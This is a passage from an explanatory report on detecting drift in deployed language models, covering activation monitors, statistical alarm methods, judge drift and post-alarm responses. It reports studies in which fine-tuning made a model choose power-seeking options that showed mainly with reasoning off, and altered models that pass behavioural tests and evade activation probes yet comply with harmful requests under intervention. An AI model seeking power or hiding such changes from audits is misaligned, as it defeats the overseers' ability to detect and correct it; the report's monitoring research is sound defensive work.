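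*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two models that choose the next token in the usual way give identical probabilities for every input, their last-layer activations must be related by an invertible linear map, provided the vectors span the whole space. A drift measure could ignore any difference that such a map accounts for, but it would need more prompts than coordinates. Otherwise, some linear map generally fits any two sets of activations perfectly, and the measure would show no drift even between unrelated models.

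Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can give nearly identical probabilities even when no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. In their construction, each possible answer has its own readout vector, and the activations for each input lie closest to the vector for its answer. A second model shuffles the answers' positions in a way that no linear map can reproduce, and moves the activations along with them. As the readout vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. The researchers found a similar mismatch between image classifiers that performed about equally well. Those classifiers were trained separately, however. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's arrangement, so it is less likely to end up with a completely different one.

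### Movement with no effect on the output

Activations can also move without changing the output when the readout weights stay the same. With weights (2, 1), adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the activation leaves the output unchanged, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (11, −20) both give an output of 2. The set of directions with this property is called the null space of the weights.

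A real layer feeds into many further layers, so its null space is harder to define. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a "behavioral null-space" as the movements that leave the model's output unchanged on every input in a chosen set, so it depends on which inputs are chosen. The paper also describes "dormant" changes, which have no effect in some contexts but alter behaviour in others. In one of its small networks, an altered activation produces the intended answer until a context value passes 0.75, and a different answer after that, whereas an ordinary activation for the intended answer would still produce it at 0.9. Similarly, an update could look harmless on short chat prompts but change the model's behaviour when a long system prompt is present.

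Distance measures are poor at telling harmless movement from movement that matters. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested three of them on a small network where they had planted hidden pathways, so they knew which movements mattered. With each measure's threshold set to catch 90% of the movements that worked through a hidden pathway, the measures also flagged between 93% and 100% of the harmless movements in the null space.

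### Zero-Direction Probing

*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes a drift measure based on a different kind of null space, the directions in which the original model's activations have no component for a given set of prompts. The monitor runs the updated model and measures how much of its activations lies along these directions. Pandey argues that because the original amount was zero, anything found there is unambiguous evidence of change.

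That is a sound way to detect that activations have changed, but it gives little information about outputs. Suppose the readout weights are (2, 1) and the original activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the second coordinate is unused.

| Change to the activation (1, 0) | Amount in the unused direction | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Moves to (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Moves to (1, 1), with readout weights (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
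| Moves to (3, 0) | 0 | 6 |

The two middle rows have the same reading but different outputs. In the last row, the output triples but the method detects nothing, because the activation moved along a direction the model already used.

Pandey connects the measure to outputs by assuming that movement along unused directions has almost no effect on the model's probabilities. But if that assumption holds, the method detects only movement that barely changes the outputs, and an alarm would be a poor sign of worse performance. Pandey acknowledges that the unused directions can differ from the directions without effect, so the assumption needs checking for each model.

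One of the paper's theorems wrongly states that any movement into the unused directions implies a change of at least a certain size in every direction. The inequality in the proof supports a change of that size only in at least one direction. An update that moves activations along a single new direction is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

The alarm threshold is also too high for most purposes. Pandey derives it by modelling the new activations as random noise of equal size in every direction. If 410 of 4,096 directions were unused, about 10% of the noise's squared magnitude would fall in them, so an alarm would require more than 10%. For an unchanged model that share is zero, and after a substantial update it could still be well below 10%.

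The result also depends on sample size. With 1,000 activation vectors and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,096 directions are unused because there are too few vectors to span the space. New prompts would have components along many of these directions even if the model hadn't changed, so the method is better suited to comparing two versions of a model on identical prompts than to detecting a shift in user requests. Pandey's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the measure would coincide with a drop in performance.

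### Kaplan's test with reasoning on and off

Drift can be harmful without appearing in a model's usual answers. In the Qwen3.5-9B experiment mentioned earlier, Kaplan gave every version the same amount of training on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of harmful answers. The version trained only on correct answers (0% harmful) is the matched control.

The main test measured self-interest with 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline options that expanded its resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task required. Another language model classified the replies. The table shows the change in the percentage of aligned answers relative to the matched control. The last column shows the movement along a power-seeking direction, as a share of the movement in the version trained entirely on harmful advice.

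| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Power-seeking reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 100% |

At 75% harmful, tests with reasoning on showed no detectable change (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4 points), and a second training run with a different random seed gave a similar result. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30.4 points less often than the control. On medical questions held back from training, this version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. With reasoning on, the change in self-interest became detectable only at 90% harmful.

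Kaplan recorded the activations on the prompts with reasoning off, but the answers that stayed the same came from the model with reasoning on. The activations match the answers given without reasoning quite well. At 75% harmful, both had reached 71% of their full shift. Activations recorded while the model wrote its answer after reasoning might have shown less drift, but he didn't measure them.

The readings are also noisier than their steady rise makes them look. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on the power-seeking reading. The 20% reading when a quarter of the data was harmful is therefore only slightly larger than the variation between seeds, while the 71% reading is well above it.

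### How much reasoning makes the difference

Kaplan then limited how long the model could reason before answering. At 75% harmful, a few sentences of reasoning removed most of the change, and longer reasoning removed little more.

| Reasoning allowed | Change at 75% harmful | Change at 100% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −20.9 points | −39.8 points |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 points | −20.4 points |
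| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 points | −15.6 points |
| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 points | −16.9 points |

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. In this run, the change at 75% harmful was −22.9 points with no reasoning, about −15 with either filler, and −4.7 with 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning. The model's own reasoning clearly had more effect than filler. The evidence that filler had any effect is weaker, because filler differed from no reasoning by a statistically clear amount in only one of four comparisons.

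Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. If so, even filler might help by moving the model partly into the mode it uses after reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. Part of the effect comes from a ceiling, since reasoning raised the control's aligned answers from 84.4% to 96.7% and left less room for differences. But this is too small to explain a 30-point gap. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation.

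The model doesn't appear to have reasoned to a harmful position and then written a safe answer. At 75% harmful, Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. This was a rough check, because he had validated the classifier on answers, not reasoning.

The matched control shows how a developer could misread the activations. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. About two thirds of the total drift from the original model therefore came from training that did not make the model more self-interested. But that training wasn't entirely harmless. In an unplanned comparison using only 35 questions with reasoning off, the control refused harmful requests 31 points less often than the original model.

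The experiment covers two small open models and two training topics, with only one training run for most doses, and it didn't test models that deliberately hide a change. Readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which affects the comparisons with reasoning on. In those tests, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably removed some of the drift, since the longest reasoning seemed to show more of it. The difference between reasoning on and off is still much larger than these errors.

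### Refusal rates that stay near their floor

A behavioural measure can also stay flat because it is too coarse. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers, or both. They recorded activations during training and measured their shape with persistent homology, which joins any two activation vectors closer than a set distance, then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops of connected points appear and later fill in. The distances at which this happens describe the shape and can be compared between checkpoints.

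Most of the reorganisation happened in the first third of training, but the three base models' refusal rate for harmful requests stayed around 2% to 3% throughout. In Phi-3, which had already learned to follow instructions, the rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

The flat refusal rates are weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because they come from only 60 prompts, so 2% to 3% is one or two refusals. The model's next-token probabilities, a more sensitive measure of its outputs, did change. The reorganisation of activations peaked before the change in probabilities in five of nine training runs, by at most five training steps, and at the same time in the other four. Monitoring activations would have given very little advance warning here.

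In repeated runs of each base model, Malhotra and colleagues also could not use the early burst of movement to distinguish the three kinds of training data. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the average activation, detected the same burst but returned to their starting level sooner.

### The audit gap

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that ordinary tests and a fixed probe on activations can both miss a serious change. They built altered versions of safe models that refused harmful requests about as reliably as the originals. A probe trained on each original model couldn't tell it from the altered version. But small changes to the altered models' internal states made them comply with harmful requests far more often than the originals. The researchers use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what passive tests can certify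 and what an intervention can reveal.

The activations had moved along a direction that the probe didn't measure. Finding that direction required comparing the model with an openly harmful version, which a developer monitoring an ordinary update wouldn't normally have. The result proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that normal training produces them. In a small survey of released models, none of the four safety-trained ones showed a large gap, although one responded more to an intervention than to a random change of the same size.

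A model may therefore give the same answers on an old jailbreak test and still have become easier to push into harmful behaviour. Someone who can edit the weights or activations of an open model could exploit that directly. In a test on one altered model, an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful behaviour also succeeded more often than on the original, so exploiting the weakness doesn't always require access to the internals.

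### Worse results with little visible drift

Performance can also decline while activations stay almost the same. Concept drift is the simplest case, since it changes the right answer to a question without changing the model's activations for that question. An event that changes the right answer can also change what people ask about, but a monitor can't rely on this indirect sign.

Tools outside the model can fail in a similar way. Suppose an assistant looks up exchange rates and the lookup service starts returning last month's figures. The model copies the figures correctly, and its activations differ no more than they would between two ordinary days, but users get wrong answers. A complete failure is easier to detect because the model receives an error message, which is very different text from an exchange rate. If the fault occurs after the model has finished, for example in a booking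 system that drops some of the model's requests, it can't affect the activations for those requests. Developers need to test the tools directly with queries whose answers they know.

Changes to a small share of inputs are hard to detect for a statistical reason. Suppose activations along some direction have a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of traffic moves by 3 standard deviations. The mean moves by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. To detect a difference 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With n inputs in each set, the standard error of the difference between the means is √(2/n), so

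n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 17,400 inputs per set.

The calculation ignores the slightly larger spread in the new data. Accounting for it would raise the number to about 18,200. If only 0.1% of traffic had moved, the test would need about 1.7 million inputs per set.

If 1% of requests had shifted and the model failed on all of them, its overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, so a general capability score might still be good enough. But a safety result could be far off. If the harm rate was 0.1% and every shifted request now produced harm, the rate would rise to about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

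A monitor can detect the shift with far fewer inputs by counting extreme values instead of averaging, but only if the direction of the change is already known. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 0.14% of evaluation inputs lie more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.63% of deployment inputs after the shift. Detecting that increase takes roughly 2,400 inputs per set.

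Checking outputs doesn't remove the difficulty. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model. Replies to different wordings of the same question aren't independent, and in some of his comparisons they made the variance up to three times as large. Labelling the most unusual inputs first helps only if the monitor rates the new requests as unusual.

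### Telling harmless drift from harmful drift

When two versions of a model are available, the check that takes the least compute is to compare their output probabilities on the same prompts. If the probabilities agree to within rounding error, the change had no effect on the outputs for those prompts, however far the activations moved. This check would identify a pure rotation immediately. It can't rule out dormant changes that affect outputs on other prompts, and Grant and colleagues point out that testing every possible context is infeasible.

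If the probabilities differ, a matched control helps explain why. Kaplan recommends that an organisation fine-tune a model twice, with and without the questionable part of the data, using the same amount of data and the same settings. The difference between the two versions estimates the effect of the content. Repeating a run with another random seed shows how much drift comes from chance, which resampling the test prompts can't do. In his experiment, the choice of prompts changed the internal readings by 1% to 3% of the full shift, while the choice of seed changed some by about 20%. A customer who knows only that a provider has updated its model can't make this comparison.

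Retesting in other configurations can reveal changes that the usual settings suppress. For a model that reasons, this means testing with reasoning on, shortened and off. Organisations without access to activations can do this too, and in Kaplan's experiment such retesting would have revealed most of what the internal readings showed. The additional tests may need more questions. Kaplan's 30 questions could detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on, but only about 6.5 to 8 points with it off, because the answers varied more. For a model used as an agent, a similar approach might be to vary the system prompt and the available tools.

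An intervention can test whether movement along a particular direction changes behaviour. Suppose aligned answers have fallen from 90% to 60%, and the average activation has moved along some direction. A researcher can shift the new model's activations back by the same amount while it answers. If aligned answers return to 88%, and a shift of equal size in a random direction leaves them at 61%, the movement probably explains most of the decline. If shifting the activations back leaves aligned answers at 60%, something else is the likely cause. When the answers haven't changed yet, the researcher can instead shift both versions' activations slightly further along the direction and see whether the new version's answers change after a smaller shift than the old version's.

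Such experiments can produce the expected change in output through a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every ordinary activation in the example. The researchers took the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class B, and added the difference between the average activations of classes A and B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The resulting activation, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), makes the unit output 0.5, and this alone changes the network's decision to class A. The intervention seems to confirm that the direction controls the decision, but the unit responsible plays no part in the network's ordinary decisions.

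Liu and Chen's check for this problem repeats the intervention while restricting the units in later layers to the range of values seen in ordinary runs with the same output. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. In language models with planted pathways, the check identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units left their normal range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A modified version did better in several of those cases but remained unreliable.

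In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task, where the researchers excluded the direction that normally carries the answer. Searching for any direction that produces the desired behaviour is therefore riskier than testing the direction in which the activations moved.

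## How is a monitor run over months of use?

The follow-up tests just described need labels and staff time, so a developer can't run them every day. A monitor helps the developer decide when they are worth running. It stays useful over months only if false alarms are rare enough that people still respond to it, and if someone rebuilds it whenever the model changes.

### Freezing the reference

The developer first stores the two reference sets (the evaluation data and a labelled sample of early use) and records everything that could change their activations, including the model version, system prompt, tools, layer, which tokens are averaged, numerical precision and serving software. The developer also needs to keep the text of the prompts, to recompute the activations when the model's weights change.

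Running a short list of fixed prompts through the live system every day also helps detect changes in the model, its configuration or the servers. Small changes in the results may come from the servers alone, as Kaplan found with an unchanged model.

### The null test and the smallest detectable change

The developer needs to know how far apart two samples of ordinary traffic usually are. Tan and colleagues point out that some distances, including Wasserstein distance, are positive even when both samples come from the same source.

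A null test measures this ordinary distance by comparing reference data with itself. Suppose the developer has eight weeks of early traffic during which labels showed steady accuracy. The distance between random halves of one week's requests shows the sampling noise. The distance between different weeks also includes ordinary variation, such as school holidays and tax deadlines. If random halves are up to 0.002 apart and different weeks are typically 0.010 apart, a new week at 0.009 is unremarkable, even though a permutation test might give it a tiny p-value.

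Eight ordinary weeks are too few to set a strict alarm level, because a ninth ordinary week would have a one-in-nine chance (11%) of being the most unusual so far. Daily windows would supply more ordinary cases, but weekdays and weekends differ, so they would need separate alarm levels.

To find the smallest change the monitor can detect, the developer can replace 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the requests in an ordinary window with requests of another kind, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose it does so 80% of the time once tax calculations replace 10% of a window of summaries. If the model is 60% accurate on tax calculations and 95% accurate on summaries, that replacement lowers its score by 3.5 points. When the monitor raises no alarm, a larger drop from this cause is unlikely, but the developer learns little about kinds of request they didn't test.

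### Fifty-two weekly tests

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the test is run weekly for a year and the 52 results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%, and the average number is 2.6. Using the same reference every week makes the results somewhat dependent, which changes these figures, but false alarms still accumulate.

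The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 52, which gives a weekly significance level of about 0.00096. The permutation test described earlier would then never raise an alarm, because with 999 shuffles its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test would need at least 1,039 shuffles. The stricter level also makes the monitor less sensitive. The table gives the smallest shift, in standard deviations along a known direction, that a comparison of means would detect 80% of the time.

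| Inputs in each set | Weekly level of 5% | Weekly level of 0.096% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

This correction works only if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. Many teams instead watch a dashboard that updates continuously. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied how to monitor a language model that grades another model's answers. He tested what he describes as standard industry practice, which is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

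### Betting against "no change"

Sequential methods let people check after every input and stop whenever they like. They are usually explained as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the inputs have changed, at odds that would be fair if they hadn't. Fair bets make no money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of change. Statisticians call the fortune an e-value. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

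A conformal test martingale is a version that bets on p-values.

1. Give each new input a strangeness score, for example the distance from its activation to the nearest reference activations.
2. Find the share of all the scores, including the new one, that are at least as large. If the new input is the 20th strangest of 1,000, its p-value is about 0.02.
3. Multiply the fortune by a number that depends on the p-value. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to sit out.

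With ε = −1 and p = 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 0.48 = 1.48, so a fortune of 10 becomes 14.8. If the next p-value is 0.90, the multiplier is 0.60 and the fortune falls to 8.9. When nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the multiplier averages exactly 1.

This multiplier never exceeds 1.5, so the fortune needs at least 12 bets to grow from 1 to 100. This minimum hardly matters with thousands of inputs, but a monitor that produced one p-value a week would take at least 12 weeks. A bolder bet, 0.5/√p, is also fair. It multiplies the fortune by 15.8 when p is 0.001, so two such weeks would be enough. However, this bet can lose almost half the fortune in a week when p is close to 1.

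A fortune can also shrink during months without a shift. If it has fallen to 0.01, it must grow 10,000-fold to reach 100. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues also use, avoids this by adding up the growth since every possible starting time. Its guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the average rate of false alarms. With a threshold of 20,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 20,000 inputs on average, or ten weeks at 2,000 inputs a week.

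The standard method adds each scored input to the comparison set, because its guarantee would fail if the set stayed frozen. If a frozen set happened to contain too few tax questions, ordinary tax questions would look strange indefinitely and the fortune could keep growing. But when every input joins the set, slow drift becomes part of what counts as normal. A developer can therefore use the martingale for quick detection and also compare each month's traffic with a frozen copy of the original set.

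The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) considers this hard to justify in deployment, where users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and tools feed results back into the conversation. The assumption also fails if weekend inputs differ from weekday ones. A monitor that tests for any change will therefore keep detecting real but harmless changes, even if it controls false alarms well.

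### Ignoring shifts that reweighting can correct

WATCH is meant to raise an alarm only when it can't correct for a shift, either because the shift is too large or because it is the wrong kind. It reweights the reference examples to match the new mix of inputs, as in the opening example of summaries and tax calculations, and computes the p-values from the weighted examples. It tests the hypothesis that the right answer to each input is unchanged and that the estimated weights are correct. An alarm means that at least one of these is false.

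A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an input shift too extreme for reweighting to correct. If only the first does, the right answers have probably changed. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis. The monitor should not raise an alarm for an influx of young adults, whom the training data cover well, but it should for a much older population or a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

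In one test on pictures, a standard martingale raised an alarm when fewer than half the pictures had been slightly brightened. WATCH did not, but it did raise one when 70% of the pictures were severely altered. On data from a survey of medical spending, WATCH needed 116 inputs on average to detect a change in the right answers, against 537 for a method that tracks the error rate directly. This comparison somewhat favors WATCH, because it is easier to show that the pattern of errors has changed than that errors have become more common.

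WATCH needs the right answer to each input soon after the prediction, which language-model developers rarely have. Without these answers, an activation monitor could run only the second martingale, which also reacts to harmless shifts. The theory behind WATCH assumes that a shift may depend on which inputs came before but not on their order, whereas in a conversation the order of earlier messages affects what comes next. Prinster and colleagues added the assumption about order in a later version of the paper because their original theorem was false without it, and they explain that their experiments don't depend on the correction. They tested WATCH on tabular data and images, not on language models.

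### Tracking the error rate

A more direct approach is to ignore input shift and test whether errors have become more common. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method calculates a lower bound on the average error since launch and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the original error plus a tolerance. The bound stays valid however often someone checks it. The method allows for any kind of shift and for labels that arrive late.

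A monitor that averages the error rate since launch can be very slow to detect a change. Suppose a model's error rate is 12% for 300 days and then jumps to 22%. If the developer tolerates a rise of 5 points, the average takes another 300 days to pass 17%, even if the monitor measures each day's error rate exactly. Restarting the calculation every month avoids this delay, but the developer then has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the restarts.

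Machine-made labels speed up detection a little. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tested a small question-answering model with one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a better way of weighting its labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm. Most developers would want a stricter limit, which would delay detection further.

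In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a model without using labels after release. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, choose a cut-off that separates inputs with large errors from the rest, and track the share of inputs whose predicted error is above it. The second model doesn't have to be accurate. In their tests on tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet usually at least three quarters of the inputs it flagged had large errors. It flagged between 40% and 90% of all inputs with large errors.

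Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of inputs flagged wrongly, averaged since launch, never exceeds the share in the original data. Suppose the second model wrongly flags 2% of all inputs and correctly flags another 8%. If users start writing in an unusual style that the first model handles well, the wrong flags might rise to 7% of inputs and set off an alarm even though the first model's performance hasn't dropped. They found only small violations of the assumption in their own tests, but a developer can't check it on new traffic without labels. Like an activation monitor, the second model can't detect concept drift.

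### When the judge changes

Many of the labels in such a system would come from a language model acting as a judge, which its provider may update without notice. A falling score can then mean either a worse product or a stricter judge. Li separates the two with anchors, which are items with fixed human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

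In Li's main test, he replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with 3.5 Flash, and the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When he gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second task. A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and if this sets off the product's alarm long before the anchors' alarm, the product is wrongly identified as the cause. To reduce this error, Li's method identifies the judge as the cause if the anchors' alarm goes off up to 300 items after the product's. It does so even if the product has also become worse, so a developer should score the product again with a judge they trust.

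### Why the monitor expires

A model update can invalidate the monitor as well as the evaluation, because reference activations, probes, trait directions and alarm levels are all specific to one set of weights. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated keeping an old safety classifier after a model update. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the activations of Qwen models, then perturbed the activations of new comments without retraining the classifier.

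The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, after a disturbance described as about one degree. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with confidence above 0.8. Someone monitoring average confidence would have seen only a mild decline, even though the classifier had stopped working.

The figure of one degree is doubtful. One of the disturbances Sahoo and colleagues test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates of a vector of length 1. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, so it turns the vector by about 31 degrees. Adding a single fixed vector of length 0.02 turns it by about one degree, but this changes every comment's score by almost the same amount, so it should hardly affect the ranking that AUROC measures. Sahoo and colleagues report that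 larger fixed shifts also reduced the classifier to chance performance, which is hard to reconcile with their formulas.

They list the size of drift in real updates as unknown, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary update would break a classifier. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes models harder to monitor, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. They recommend retraining safety classifiers with every model update and checking them on labelled data each time, which is sound advice even if real drift is milder than in the experiment.

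Updating an activation monitor for a new model version means running the stored prompts through that version before release, retraining any probes, and repeating the null test and the tests with planted changes. If both versions process the same live requests for a week or two, the old monitor can keep working until the new monitor is ready.

### What happens after an alarm

The developer should decide in advance what an alarm triggers, who makes the decision and by when. Otherwise people who want to keep the product running can raise the alarm threshold.

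The first step is to rule out a technical fault, using the fixed daily prompts. The next is to find which requests changed, for example by grouping activations into clusters and comparing each cluster's share with its share in the reference. Dolin and colleagues use this step to decide which new labels to collect, though they say that finding the worst-affected subgroup is an unsolved problem. Finding the affected requests is easier if separate monitors already cover the main types of request. In Li's tests, a single monitor for all traffic never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of items. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it.

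Reviewers then label a sample. If the model is right 88% of the time, 400 random cases give a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

Random sampling is wasteful if only a small part of the traffic has moved. Suppose accuracy is 60% on the tenth of requests that moved and 91% on the rest. A random sample of 400 would contain about 40 moved requests, which gives a margin of 15 points on their accuracy. Taking 200 from each group instead narrows that margin to 7 points. The margin on overall accuracy, calculated by weighting the groups by their true shares, rises only from 3.2 to 3.6 points.

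Measuring rare harms takes far more labels. If none of the 400 responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.75%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses, with none harmful.

The developer also re-runs whichever evaluation the alarm puts in doubt. If the inputs shifted, the evaluation needs new questions that resemble the changed requests. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that replaying production conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately, so recorded requests from the affected group are a good source of questions if users have agreed to this use.

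The monitor's results should lead to one of a few prepared responses. Xie lists recalibration, falling back to another system, auditing, human review and suspending a feature. The rules below are one possible set.

| Result | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and safety results are within the agreed margin | Accept the change and add the new traffic as a further reference |
| One type of request falls below the margin | Restrict it, or send it to another model or to human reviewers |
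| The new version fails an evaluation that the old one passed | Restore the old version |
| The margin of error is too wide to decide | Label more cases by a fixed date, with restrictions in the meantime |

Accepting a change shouldn't erase the original reference, or a long series of small declines could pass without an alarm.

### Access, cost and privacy

Only those who run the model can read its activations, which means the developer, a hosting company with the weights, or anyone running an open model. Partly for this reason, Xie argues that monitoring methods should start from observable conversations and treat internal representations as an optional refinement. A customer with only API access can monitor text and outputs, send fixed prompts every day, and ask the provider for notice of updates.

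Outside evaluators might gain access by working inside the developer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes this for testing developers' claims about the monitors that oversee AI agents used internally. It mentions that a first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.

Storage costs little if the monitor keeps one vector per request. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, takes about 8 kilobytes, so a million requests take about 8 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs less than 20 cents a month. If the monitor instead keeps a vector for every layer and token, the 500-token request with 16,000 vectors takes 131 megabytes, and storing a million requests of that size costs about $2,600 a month.

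Labels usually cost more than storage. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour takes five minutes per case, 400 cases cost $1,000. Model judges are much cheaper. At the prices in Li's paper, an expensive judge could score a million short responses for about $1,560, and his combination of cheap and expensive judges would reduce that to about $1,000, or to $330 with weaker detection. Reading activations saves little money compared with using these judges, so it has to be justified by detecting changes that a judge would miss.

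Stored activations are also a privacy risk. The same newsletter describes natural language autoencoders, tools that translate activations into readable descriptions, so a vector stored without its text can still reveal what a user asked about. Developers should protect activations as they protect conversations and delete both together. They can reduce the risk by keeping only averages, or only each request's strangeness score and the current fortune. But they can't run a permutation test on averages alone, and they can't recompute old activations after an update if they have deleted the text.

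### Practice in late 2026

Some developers already read activations in production, mainly to catch misuse or misbehaviour in individual conversations. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use activation probes that take little compute to decide which exchanges a language model should examine more closely. Anthropic's probes read all layers, over both the request and the answer, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, over the request only, to detect cyberattacks. Every method Google DeepMind tested missed known jailbreaks more than 1% of the time.

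In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. His team at Anthropic is concerned that models will do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch from outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

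The probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind check whether each exchange is dangerous. Testing whether an evaluation still applies would also require comparing the distribution of activations over weeks with a fixed reference. A company that already reads activations for every request could add this comparison with few extra resources.

Dolin and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines for medical software, which emphasise statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which emphasises monitoring after deployment. But a review they cite found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.
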